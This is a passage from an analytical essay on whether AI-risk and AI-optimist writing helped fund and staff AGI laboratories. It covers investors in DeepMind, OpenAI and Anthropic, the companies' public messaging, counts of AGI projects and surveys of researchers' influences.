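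Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to the Millicosm blog's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to open with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby puts the sum at $2 million, for half the company, and Torres puts it at $1.85 million.

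Torres argues in Salon that without the Summit DeepMind might not have started, or might have started later. Mallaby's account supports this, since he says that Hassabis had no plan B and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. But Hassabis prepared for a year to meet that one investor, and might have reached him another way.

Thiel doesn't seem to have funded the institute because of a warning. In a talk at the Oxford Union, which New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes, he recalled it as pushing "accelerationist utopian" technology, with a little care. By 2015, he said, it had shifted from transhumanism to something Luddite. His dates are off, since the institute was publishing plain warnings by 2010, which he either hadn't noticed or hadn't minded. He also has a motive to misremember. In September 2025 he told an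 audience that the Antichrist of this century would be someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, and he may prefer to think that the man he funded used to agree with him.

His actions are consistent with his recollection, however. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who wanted to make AGI safe would have had more reason to stay as the field grew.

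So DeepMind's first investment came through a risk writer's introduction, from someone who had backed that writer as an optimist. The Summit is equally hard to assign to one camp. Torres counts it for the doomers because Yudkowsky helped to found it, but so did Kurzweil, whose bestseller had come out a year earlier. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded.

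### Four pitches by one founder

Hassabis adjusted his case to his listener. He first talked to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, then made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. When Thiel's partners later asked where the product was, he told them that AI was the biggest invention in the history of humanity and asked whether they really wanted him to name a product. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* reports that one early investor described the aim as "finding God's algorithm". Thiel's partners heard the most direct version of the argument that AGI was a great prize, but they eventually stopped investing.

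Hassabis emphasized the danger of AI when he talked to Musk. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested.

Larry Page of Google wanted to buy DeepMind after he watched a demonstration of its system that learned to play old Atari video games. Google bought the company at the beginning of 2014 for £400 million, or about $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more, but Zuckerberg would not accept their two conditions, which were that nobody would use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. Hassabis had also tested Zuckerberg over dinner by praising augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about these as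 about AI, and Hassabis concluded that he did not see why AI mattered more.

Page was an optimist about AI. At the birthday party where he called Musk a specieist, he described a digital utopia in which humans would merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. The merging resembles Kurzweil's forecast, and Page had hired Kurzweil to work on language at Google in December 2012. But Page's father was an academic who had worked on early AI, so Page probably did not need Kurzweil to interest him in it. In a TED interview in March 2014, he gave a simpler reason for his excitement about DeepMind: its program had taught itself to play the games from the images on the screen.

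The large companies would probably have paid for AI talent without any talk of utopia. In late 2012, Hinton and two of his students auctioned themselves after showing how accurately a neural network could recognise objects such as flowers and dogs. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid, though DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent for safety's sake, but the prices helped to convince him that it couldn't. After Google bought DeepMind, Mallaby says, it put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research in London.

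### Tallinn's reason for investing

Jaan Tallinn supports Torres's argument much better than Thiel does, because a warning did lead him to invest. He was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at San Francisco's airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Torres instead credits Yudkowsky's blog posts. Both accounts are probably right, since Tallinn is likely to have read Yudkowsky's work before such a long meeting.

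Tallinn has explained his investments by saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The strategy works only if the company would have raised the money anyway, so that a worried investor replaces an indifferent one and the amount going into AGI stays the same. If the company would otherwise have fallen short, his money adds a competitor to the race.

The argument looks sound for DeepMind. Tallinn has said he took no part in the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, though he also sat on its board. The argument is more doubtful for Anthropic, whose first round he led in May 2021. Torres says $25 million of the money was his own. Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another laboratory was also "proliferation", which might speed everyone up.

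In 2023 he concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that none of the labs he had funded signed the open letter from an institute he had co-founded, which called for a six-month pause. He still thought Anthropic was by far the most careful lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing its work. He fits Torres's description better than any other funder does. A writer who warned about AI convinced him, he invested because of what he had learned, and by his own account the companies he backed became part of the problem.

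### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that treats advanced AI as one of several possible global catastrophes, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. *OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) explains the foundation's reasoning. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed general support. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance.

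The foundation's staff said that this partnership mattered more to the case for the grant than anything OpenAI would do with the money. They wanted close involvement with one of the few organisations that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, and they named only OpenAI and DeepMind as clear examples. They argued that working inside such an organisation would make safety research more respectable and give people who wanted to do it better careers. They also thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk.

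At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed with this part of the message because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements with OpenAI.

Ben Hoffman objected at the time in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, where he described the grant as buying a seat on the board. He worried that OpenAI, by presenting ordinary capabilities work as a route to safe superintelligence, would draw money and attention away from people working on the control problem. Karnofsky later accepted much of the description but not the criticism. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, he told Patel that part of the grant was for the seat, so that Open Philanthropy could help with governance at a crucial early time.

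Open Philanthropy's grant made up about a fifth of the donations OpenAI has reported receiving. OpenAI announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Personal relationships may also explain the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The foundation had published its case for working on AI risk before the grant, so it would probably have funded someone in the field anyway, but these relationships may have influenced its choice of OpenAI as much as anything its staff had read.

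The board seat did not give people worried about AI risk lasting control. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. The company's large investors and most of its employees objected, and he returned within five days.

### Anthropic's investors, before and after ChatGPT

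Anthropic, the Amodeis' company, raised $124 million in its first round. Among its investors, Anthropic (2021) listed Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. All but Schmidt had a record of giving money to reduce large-scale risks. The company said it would do research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", with an emphasis on making them steerable and understandable. It did not mention extinction or a race in the announcement, and Dario Amodei thanked the investors for supporting a company that expected to concentrate on research for the time being. By 2021 a team that had worked on GPT-3 could surely have raised money elsewhere, but ordinary investors might have wanted a product sooner.

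Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round in April 2022. He was an effective altruist, as were some of the FTX colleagues who joined him. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) also lists Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors, and gives the company's staff as about 40. Anthropic said the money was for large-scale experiments on the safety of big models. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers.

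After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the company's case to investors changed. In early 2023 it was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. AIwire (2023) reported, from documents that TechCrunch had obtained, that the company told investors its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The company also told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This lead is the power prize, which Bostrom had analysed as a hazard and the company now presented as a reason to invest.

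Amazon and Google then committed a combined $6 billion, and both were selling Anthropic the computing power it needed. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and its finance chief attributed the round to exponential growth in customer demand (Anthropic, 2025). The company was telling investors that annual revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune's *How Anthropic grew* (2025).

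### Microsoft and SoftBank

After Musk left its board in early 2018, OpenAI needed a new source of money. Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a conference in Sun Valley, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the announcement, Nadella talked about making AI available to everyone while keeping safety in view, and Altman called AGI the most important technological development in human history.

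Microsoft's executives gave a different reason in private. The month before, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Google had got ahead in machine learning. He was describing a race in which Microsoft stood to gain or lose market share. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the American government's antitrust case against Google.

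In 2022 Gates told Altman and Brockman over dinner that he doubted large language models could work, and that he would stay sceptical until one could pass an advanced biology exam for high-school students. Five months later they returned with GPT-4, which got 59 of the exam's 60 multiple-choice questions right. By October, according to Metz and colleagues, Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology across its online services.

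Among investors, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank sounds most like Kurzweil. In Barcelona in February 2017 he said that within thirty years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000. He said he fully believed the Singularity was coming, and that this was why he was in a hurry to collect cash and invest it. That May SoftBank announced that its Vision Fund had raised more than $90 billion, about half of it from Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund.

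If Son raised that money by talking about the Singularity, it was the largest sum that optimism about AI had ever brought in. But his belief doesn't seem to have guided how he invested it, and very little went to anyone building AGI. The fund bought shares in ride-hailing, food-delivery and office-rental companies, including Uber and WeWork, and in early 2019 it sold its whole stake in Nvidia, whose chips the AI laboratories depend on.

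Son did eventually pay for AGI. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, then the largest on record, at a valuation of $300 billion. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic's $600 million raise* that SoftBank was to provide $30 billion. The year before, Son had told his shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. He gave the Singularity as his reason in both 2017 and 2025. The difference was that by 2025 OpenAI had a product with hundreds of millions of users.

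### Early cheques and later sums

| Funder | Date | Recipient and amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel and his firm | 2010 | DeepMind, about $2 million | A contrarian bet |
| Tallinn | From 2011 | DeepMind, about 1% of the company | To displace money that doesn't care |
| Google | 2014 | DeepMind, about $650 million | Excitement at a program that taught itself games |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million | A say in safety and governance |
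| Microsoft | 2019 | OpenAI, $1 billion | AI for everyone; privately, catching up with Google |
| Tallinn and others | 2021 | Anthropic, $124 million | Reliable and steerable AI |
| Bankman-Fried and others | 2022 | Anthropic, $580 million | Safety experiments on large models |
| Amazon and Google | 2023 | Anthropic, $6 billion | Partnership on cloud computing |
| SoftBank and others | 2025 | OpenAI, $40 billion | Superintelligence |
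| Institutional investors | 2025 | Anthropic, $13 billion | Customer demand |

Even counting all of Anthropic's first two rounds, Thiel's cheque and Open Philanthropy's grant, the money from people worried about AI comes to less than $750 million. OpenAI's 2025 round alone was more than fifty times as large.

Small sums can still matter if they arrive when nobody else will pay. Thiel's $2 million kept DeepMind going until it had something to show Page, who then paid about 300 times as much for the company. Good had expected large grants to follow results in a similar way. But the first money has mattered less with each new laboratory. In 2010 there was almost no one else to ask. By 2015 Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a company without a product, so other rich people had a price to go by, and by 2021 investors could also look at GPT-3.

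The claim that investors worried about AI came first and commercial investors supplied most of the money later is therefore only partly right. It fits Anthropic best, although its $580 million round was too large to count as seed money. DeepMind's first investor was a technology enthusiast, and the worried investor followed him. Among the people who pledged early donations to OpenAI, Musk was frightened of AI but Thiel was not. Large investors mostly responded to visible results, such as the Atari games, the biology exam and revenue.

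### What the companies promised

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders described AI's possible benefits and damage in the same sentence and promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement was aimed at researchers, since a charity had no shares to sell. According to a 2016 article by Cade Metz in *Wired*, Brockman had taken ten researchers he hoped to hire to a winery in Napa Valley and given them three weeks to decide, and nine accepted. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, said rival companies had made him "borderline crazy" offers of two or three times his market value.

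OpenAI offered high pay as well as a mission. Its tax filings show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. He told the *New York Times* that he had turned down offers of several times that amount, so he valued the mission, the colleagues or the freedom to publish highly. We can't tell from this how much AGI itself attracted him.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, contains all three messages. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and promises to use it for the benefit of all. It expresses concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety, and commits OpenAI to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But it also argues that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because advocating safety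 would not be enough. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that OpenAI expected staff to internalise the Charter to move up its pay scale.

OpenAI's pitch to investors was more purely about the prize. In March 2019 it created a company that could take their money, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times what they put in. Such a cap matters only if someone expects higher returns. That May, Altman told an audience of venture capitalists that the cap was needed because OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is, roughly, everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Bostrom had calculated the value of that region to argue for caution, and Altman used the same idea to explain why one group of investors should not own it all. He also admitted that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and said it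 had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make them a return.

OpenAI's legal terms more soberly advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. The power a single winner might have had justified the cap, and when Altman stopped expecting one, investors got ordinary shares.

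Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is mostly about the benefits of AI. He suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He said he had avoided the subject partly because companies that talk about the upside sound like propagandists. He discussed the AI race in a passage on governments, recommending that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The rival in that passage is an authoritarian state, whereas in OpenAI's recruiting it had been Google.

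In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", whose title borrows the optimists' word. He wrote that the take-off had started and that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach. He named no rival and discussed danger in a short passage near the end, where he said that researchers should work out how to align AI with what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

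Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement on "personal superintelligence" has even less about danger. He said that superintelligence was in sight, that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would be careful about what it released openly. He accused other laboratories of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. He was recruiting heavily that summer, and a few pay packages were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He told the news site The Information that candidates wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. By then researchers already saw AGI as a prize, and he only had to persuade them that Meta was a good place to pursue it.

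Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI again in January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that he warned of weapons, loss of control, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. He asked governments for progressive taxes and the rich for more philanthropy. That September he went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026).

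Writing on AI risk also drew people into AGI work without the companies' help. Torres quotes a *New York Times* article that found effective altruists "beat the drum so loudly" about AGI that many young people decided to work on it, and that every major laboratory had some of them on its staff. Many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists. This is good evidence of a recruiting effect, though some of these people went into safety research and would say they were slowing the danger down. At Anthropic, safety research is hard to separate from building AGI, because the company argues that safety researchers need to study the most capable models.

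### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some critics suspect that the companies warn about AI to sell it, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. The suspicion is understandable because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that nobody forced them to.

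The heads of the companies with the most AI to sell have mostly played down fear of it, which is not what we would expect if fear sold AI. Nadella told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and his successor, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about benefits that would astound everyone and did not mention extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps gained more than anyone from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk is the main exception, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft signed the 2023 statement.

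Zuckerberg thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet him in 2014, hoping he would tone his warnings down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a Californian bill that would have given AI developers legal safety duties. Altman also sounded more optimistic after his alarmed blog posts of 2015. In 2023, shortly before OpenAI briefly dismissed him, he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that we were heading for the best world ever.

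This is strong evidence against an industry-wide ploy, but weaker evidence about small laboratories, which had no products in their early years and needed people to believe their work was important. Mallaby says every early laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. He had expected to be tactful about comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but the founders raised the comparison themselves. Altman mentioned sharing a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, and Hassabis told him that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a crossing near DeepMind's first office. These men may have been sincerely afraid and also flattered by the comparison.

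Anthropic is the hardest case, because it has not softened its warnings as its revenue has risen. Kahn calls Amodei's January essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere. Businesses like models that are reliable and easy to control, and Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk has helped make its models both. Some of the warnings can also work as sales claims, whatever their author intends. Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and asked governments to prepare. An employer can read the same prediction as a sign of how much he might save on wages, and in 2023 Anthropic had given investors a very similar forecast as a reason to invest.

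## Counts of AGI projects, surveys of researchers and the timing of entry

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have left the fullest records of how they raised money and hired people, but dozens of less famous groups have tried to build AGI. If optimist or risk writing drew many people into AGI work, it probably influenced some people in these groups too. Researchers have made two counts of the groups and have run a few surveys asking people in and around AI about their influences. This evidence is less vivid than a founder's emails, but it covers people whom no biographer has interviewed.

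### Two counts of AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Seth Baum (2017) tried to list every group working on AGI and found 45 in 30 countries. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, he searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists and the web, and added groups he already knew. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

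Most of the rise from 45 to 72 came from better searching. The second team also used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers. These new sources supplied 26 of the 39 projects missing from the first list. With the old methods the team would have found about 46 projects, one more than in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues also worked out that 24 of the 39 had already existed in 2017, and revised the 2017 count to 70. Between the two surveys, 13 projects stopped and 15 began.

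The number of declared AGI projects hardly changed in years when *Superintelligence* was already famous and companies were spending heavily on AI. Neither the books nor the spending seems to have led many more people to found projects in that period. But a hobbyist's spare-time program and DeepMind each count as one project. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, while the largest had over a hundred. If fifty researchers had joined OpenAI because of a book, the number of projects would have stayed the same.

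Because there were too many to examine one by one, the researchers also left out groups that worked only on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Google Brain as mainly a narrow AI project, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Counting only groups that say they are building AGI can therefore miss some of those that do most to advance it.

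### What the projects said they wanted

The researchers classified each project's goals from its public statements. A humanitarian goal meant benefiting humanity, including by ending poverty or disease. An intellectual goal meant advancing knowledge, or building AGI for the achievement itself. A profit goal meant making money for the builders, and a transhumanist goal meant benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI. A project could have several goals. The table shows the 2017 projects as Baum first found them, the fuller 2017 list that the second team reconstructed, and the 2020 list, all classified by the 2020 rules.

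| | 2017, first list | 2017, fuller list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Transhumanist goal | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledge safety issues only | 4 | 11 | 12 |
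| Dismiss safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The profit figure is almost certainly too low. For-profit companies ran 45 of the projects in the 2020 survey, but the researchers counted a goal only if somebody on the project stated it outright. Nobody stated a goal of military advantage or personal benefit for the builders. The data therefore don't show anyone pursuing AGI for power, but few people with that goal would state it on a website.

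The count of five transhumanist projects out of 72 doesn't show that the optimists had little influence, because the categories don't separate their ideas from those of writers on AI risk. Kurzweil's promise to end illness would count as humanitarian, and so would Bostrom's hope in 2003 that superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty. Founders inspired by either man could therefore have stated the same mission.

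The European Commission funded one of the largest projects, the Human Brain Project, partly in the hope of reviving Europe's economy, a reason that had little to do with either literature. The project was an attempt to simulate the brain on computers. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 39 more groups that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, more than a third of all those that claimed the label. They suspected that some used the term to attract attention, which would make AGI a valuable brand. By 2020 the idea of AGI as a prize had evidently spread far enough for people to borrow it, though the count doesn't show who had spread it.

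### What silence about safety implies

In 2020, 42 of the 72 projects either dismissed safety concerns or had no public position on safety. If writing on AI risk had drawn most of the founders into the field, we would expect more of them to mention the risk. The count is therefore evidence against that explanation, but how strong that evidence is depends on how such warnings influence people.

A founder's silence about safety is weak evidence against Torres, whose theory predicts some silence because it concerns readers who keep the idea of AGI as a prize and drop the warning. As an invented example, suppose that risk writing recruited 30% of founders, and that 20% of these recruits said nothing about safety, compared with 60% of other founders. A silent founder would then have only a 12.5% chance of being a recruit. If half of the recruits were silent instead, the chance would be about 26%,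 close to the 30% for all founders.

A company's work on safety doesn't show that a risk writer recruited its founders either, because an employee, a funder or a customer may have asked for it. Kurzweil's forecast impressed Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the company still hired safety researchers.

In 2020, 19 of the 42 projects based only in companies (45%) had at least acknowledged safety issues, as had 5 of the 13 based only in universities (38%). Chance could easily produce that gap with so few projects, although the two surveys describe a group of companies that want to help humanity and work on safety, and a group of universities that pursue knowledge and neglect safety.

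### Asking people what influenced them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran the most detailed survey of this kind, covering people who were doing or considering work that the foundation thought important for the long-term future, much of it on risks from advanced AI. Advisers suggested people whose careers looked especially valuable, and Open Philanthropy offered them $200 each to complete a questionnaire that typically took about three hours. It invited 242 people, and 217 completed the questionnaire. About 68% had studied science, engineering or a related subject.

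Eli Rose, who designed the survey with a colleague, found that the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, along with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, were among the most important influences on most of the measures used. The questionnaire listed Bostrom by name as a possible influence. Open Philanthropy reports that people occasionally mentioned transhumanist writing like Kurzweil's, unprompted, when they described how they first met these ideas.

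This result is weaker evidence for the risk writers' influence than it looks, because people who work on AI risk will tend to name writers on AI risk. The recruiting effect concerns people who build AGI, and most of the respondents were not doing that. Some did work at OpenAI, and they tended to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. So some people from this circle had joined an AGI laboratory by 2020, as Torres says, but we can't tell whether they joined because of a book.

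Respondents also gave written work less credit than its authors' fame might suggest. Each could name the four things that had most increased their positive impact on the world, and together they gave 867 answers. About 38% of the answers were particular organisations, people, works or discussion groups. Roughly 15% of those, or about 6% of all answers, were books, blogs or other writing. Conversations and other direct contact with particular people got about twice as much credit. Some of those people had probably read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so writing may also have had an indirect effect that the survey can't measure.

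The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. The foundation itself ranked first or second among the influences when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without one. Open Philanthropy reports that, in a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose an influence from the list over one that they had earlier named as among the most important in their lives. Asking a laboratory founder "Did Bostrom influence you?" is likely to produce a similar distortion.

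The survey also covered mostly success stories, as Rose acknowledges. The advisers' lists did not include people whom these ideas had put off entirely, so the results can't show how many readers of *Superintelligence* decided to stay out of AI. Those readers would reduce the net recruiting effect of risk writing.

Some respondents first encountered these ideas in a post about AGI and superintelligence on the popular blog Wait But Why. The post combined Kurzweil's optimistic timelines with Bostrom's warnings about the dangers, so no survey could show which of the two had drawn those readers to the field.

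### Smaller surveys, and what nobody asked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 published authors and graduate students in AI, a more useful sample here than people already worried about AI. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least worried. If so many experts barely knew the risk writers' ideas, those ideas are unlikely to have drawn most of them into the field. But the questions covered familiarity and belief, not reasons for entering AI, and the small minority who build AGI may know the subject better than experts in general.

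Very few people have been asked directly about their motives. For *Optimists at Heart* (2022), researchers on AI for games asked 114 conference-paper authors why they did the work. They received 27 replies and advised readers to treat the figures as anecdotal. *How to become an AI safety researcher* drew on interviews with eleven people and warned that they were not a random sample. A comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a survey that essentially asked 70 people what had converted them to worrying about AI. Its organisers offered to share the results privately.

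*What AI researchers read*, a pilot study of the leisure reading of twenty AI researchers in Britain, comes closest to the right question. It identifies career choice as one of six areas where literature plays a role. But twenty interviews can't show how common such an influence is, and even a very high figure would be hard to interpret. In a comparable survey of 239 British astronomers and space scientists, *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022), about 93% liked or loved science fiction. The survey did not establish why, and its author thought it likely that astronomy and science fiction simply appeal to the same people.

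None of these surveys asked a broad sample of AI researchers whether Kurzweil or Bostrom had led them into the field. The large surveys that already ask researchers when they expect AGI could easily add this question. It would have to offer other answers, such as a teacher, a salary or an impressive program, to avoid the distortion that Open Philanthropy found.

### Dates of books and dates of breakthroughs

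Without that survey, one might look at dates. If people started AGI projects soon after a particular book came out, the book may have prompted them. The table lists five well-known texts alongside the technical news of the time and some of the ventures that began around then.

| Text | Technical news | What began around then |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Perceptrons and early AI programs | No company to build AGI |
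| Vinge, 1993 | Steadily faster chips | Webmind, late 1990s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | Yudkowsky's institute, 2000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hinton and colleagues train deeper neural networks, 2006 | Singularity Summit, 2006; first AGI conference, 2008; DeepMind, 2010 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The image-recognition result, 2012; DeepMind's Atari program, 2013 | OpenAI, 2015 |

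The image-recognition result came from a contest called ImageNet, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left the right answer out of its five guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the best competitor. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

Neither *Superintelligence* nor the 2012 result can have caused DeepMind's founding in 2010, because both came later. But the book's ideas could have had an influence earlier, since the ideas in a famous book often reach specialists years before the book does. Bostrom had been publishing on the subject since 1998, and Legg was already using Yudkowsky's vocabulary in 2009.

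Dates are much weaker evidence that a text did cause something, because there were so many texts. Ten of the twelve works compared earlier appeared between 1993 and 2014, never more than five years apart. Any laboratory that started between 1993 and 2019 therefore opened within five years of one of them, even if its founder had read none.

Two projects on the 2020 list show how misleading a chart by year can be. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta, which bases its AI on a theory of the brain, and Henry Markram started Blue Brain, a brain simulation in Switzerland. Both would appear beside Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but they began months before the book came out that September. Similarly, Doug Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense, in 1984, the year after Vinge's first article on the Singularity. Lenat was working for a research consortium that American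 companies had formed in response to a Japanese government programme.

The choice of texts looks even more arbitrary if the timeline goes further back. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. No one starts the timeline of AGI laboratories with Adams, because his predictions were not followed by anything resembling such a laboratory.

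People also take time to act on what they read. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey typically took two to four years to go from first hearing the ideas to being known to its advisers. A 17-year-old who read Kurzweil in 1999 might have finished a doctorate around 2010, just before neural networks took off. Anyone comparing dates has to assume some delay, and assuming a long one makes it possible to match almost any book to almost any laboratory.

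The hardest problem is that technical progress affects the books as well as the laboratories. Fisher and Severini say that the singularity movement formed in the 1980s and 1990s partly because people had noticed how quickly computer hardware was improving. Kurzweil based his forecast on that improvement. *Superintelligence* probably found more readers because it appeared two years after the ImageNet result, when newspapers had begun to cover AI heavily. If progress persuades some people to write about AGI and others to build it, books and laboratories will appear together even if the books have no effect on the laboratories.

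Suppose the number of people who enter AGI work in a year is a + bB + cT, where a is the number who would come anyway, B is how much potential entrants have read about AGI, and T is how much technical news they have heard. The recruiting effects of the reading and the news are b and c. If B and T rise together, so that B equals T every year, the formula becomes a + (b + c)T. The yearly figures then give the sum of b and c, but not the value of each.

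### What a better test would need

To separate b from c, researchers would need to compare people who had heard the same technical news but had read different amounts about AGI. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have a thousand computing students, and ten students a year from each group go into AGI work before 2012. After the ImageNet result, a popular course in the first group assigns *Superintelligence*, and nobody in the second group reads it. Later, 30 students a year from the first group and 22 from the second go into AGI work. The technical news would explain the rise of 12 that both groups share, and the book would explain the other 8 in the first group. Someone who looked only at the first group would credit the book with all 20.

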